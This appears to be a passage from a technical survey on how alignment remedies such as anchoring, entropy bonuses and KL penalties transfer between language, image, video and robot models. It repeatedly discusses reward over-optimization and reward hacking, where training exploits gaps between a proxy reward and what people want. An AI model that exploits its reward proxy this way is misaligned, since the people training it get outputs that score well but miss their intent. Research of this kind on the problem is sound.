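Anchoring on the preferred output transfers best across domains. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests two versions of this technique for language models, one of which adds the log-likelihood of the preferred answer to DPO's loss. ThermoDPO does much the same for images, and adding a supervised term made Flow-DPO work on robots.

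Entropy remedies from language models transfer poorly to image models. Tan and colleagues applied several of them to Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, an image model. They combined six diversity measures into a score from 0 to 1 and did the same for quality.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 0.389 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| With KL penalty | 0.319 | 0.165 |
| With wider upper clipping limit | 0.617 | 0.066 |
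| With entropy bonus | 0.473 | 0.018 |
| With entropy bonus on image features | 0.478 | 0.376 |
| Tan and colleagues' method, weight 0.05 | 0.842 | 0.335 |

The ordinary entropy bonus restored almost none of the original variety. Computing the bonus on image features restored nearly all of it but lowered quality. Building it into the reward, as the paper's own method does, avoided the drop in quality. Both of these versions use PickScore's features, which also feed into one of the diversity measures. The reward-based version also worked on a video model, Wan2.1, where the ordinary bonus had failed again. So rewarding randomness still worked in diffusion models, but only after changing the quantity used to measure it.

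Studies disagree about whether the KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so it was no better than stopping early. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with Flow-GRPO on images. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such disagreements. In its analysis, the penalty preserves variety and helps a capable starting model but holds back a weak one, and it lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

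Updating the reward model during training has a similar weakness in language and video. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used new expert scores to correct a proxy that outputs a single number, but training over-optimized the corrected proxy within 200 steps every time. Su and colleagues found that retraining a video scorer didn't prevent the loss of motion until they added anchors.

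Correcting one of the raters' shortcuts can create another fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favors wordy answers, while some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalize them. In video, CoRe restored motion but lowered imaging quality.

Some advice from language models would do harm if developers applied it directly to diffusion models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links likelihood displacement to pairs whose two answers look similar to the model, so language developers have a reason to avoid such pairs. DenseDPO builds similar pairs because they stop raters from choosing between fast and slow clips. DenseDPO didn't track how well the model fit the preferred videos, so nobody knows whether those pairs also cause displacement.

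Remedies can also transfer from diffusion models to language models. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely than the original model to solve it at least once in many attempts, a sign that it has lost alternative solutions. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate the reasoning as a block of numbers, tunes that model with Flow-GRPO and pushes the blocks in a group apart during denoising. A language model then writes the answer. This method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9.4 percentage points on code and 5.7 on mathematics in one attempt, and also beat the original model over many attempts. Since it changes the model as well as the training, the result doesn't show how much pushing the blocks apart contributed.

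### Moving outputs and reweighting them

Han and colleagues object that preference tuning mostly changes how often a language model gives each possible answer, whereas in a flow model it changes the route from noise to output. One update can therefore shift every image slightly and cause manifold drift. They expect this drift to be more dangerous in robots, where it means unexpected behavior, but they tested only images.

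Language models can drift too, since displaced probability can go to answers unlike anything in the data. But each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so a small update can't produce a slightly malformed word the way it can produce a slightly malformed hand or a grip a few millimeters off. The anchor helps in both settings, though a test on language models wouldn't reveal small errors like these.

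### What variety is worth

Varied outputs matter less for a robot than for an image generator. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, they matter mainly because another attempt might succeed. The right strength for a remedy that preserves variety therefore depends on the task.

The value of variety differs less between domains during training, because a model that stops trying alternatives can't learn that one of them is better. Kang and colleagues make this point about reasoning, and the robot attempts in *ExToken* also became more alike as success stalled. Developers in each domain therefore have a reason to watch for an early loss of variety, even if they would accept a final model with little variety.

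### Comparing unlike studies

Few of these comparisons hold anything constant. Gao and colleagues judged the KL penalty with a gold reward model, while Liu and colleagues used several learned scorers, so they may disagree partly because they measured quality differently. Robotics is only beginning to get common tests. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and checks separately for problems such as mistaking movement for its intended effect.

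A few studies do apply one idea in several domains. Tan and colleagues used the same method on images and video. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) tests one theory of collapse on language, images and continuous control, and reports that mixing in varied data keeps diversity from disappearing. But in one of its main language experiments, a small model trains repeatedly on its own text, which isn't preference tuning, so the paper supports a common mechanism of collapse more than a common effect of alignment methods.

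### Similar symptoms with different causes

A fall in true quality can have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an example exactly, using a model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. It compares two flawed proxies whose largest errors are the same size. With the first, which overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, the true reward rises to 0.67 and later falls to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. With the second, which overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Early stopping therefore helps with the first proxy, but with the second it is better not to train at all.

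*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats text, image and agent failures as one phenomenon. This is reasonable at a high level, since in each case training exploits a gap between the proxy and what people want, but it is too broad to help choose a remedy. A much more specific explanation is that the loss depends only on a margin. This implies that an anchor on the preferred output should help, and it did for text, images and robot actions.

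### Which premises stand

The models share an objective, apart from the KL penalty, and this is enough to support the weaker claim about mathematics. The likelihood substitutes work well enough on images to raise rewards, but the problems with diffusion language models show that they aren't guaranteed to work in general.

The premise about failures is partly true. Imperfect rewards cause over-optimization in all four domains, and losses that depend only on the margin between preferred and rejected outputs worsen the model's fit to the preferred ones in three. Diversity loss has the same cause in language and images, but its cause in video and robotics is less clear. The shortcuts raters take are only loosely similar across domains.

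The premise that remedies transfer is the weakest. Anchoring transfers well, entropy bonuses have to be rebuilt, and results for the KL penalty conflict. The stronger claim requires remedies that developers can trust before testing them in the new domain, and so far only anchoring comes close.
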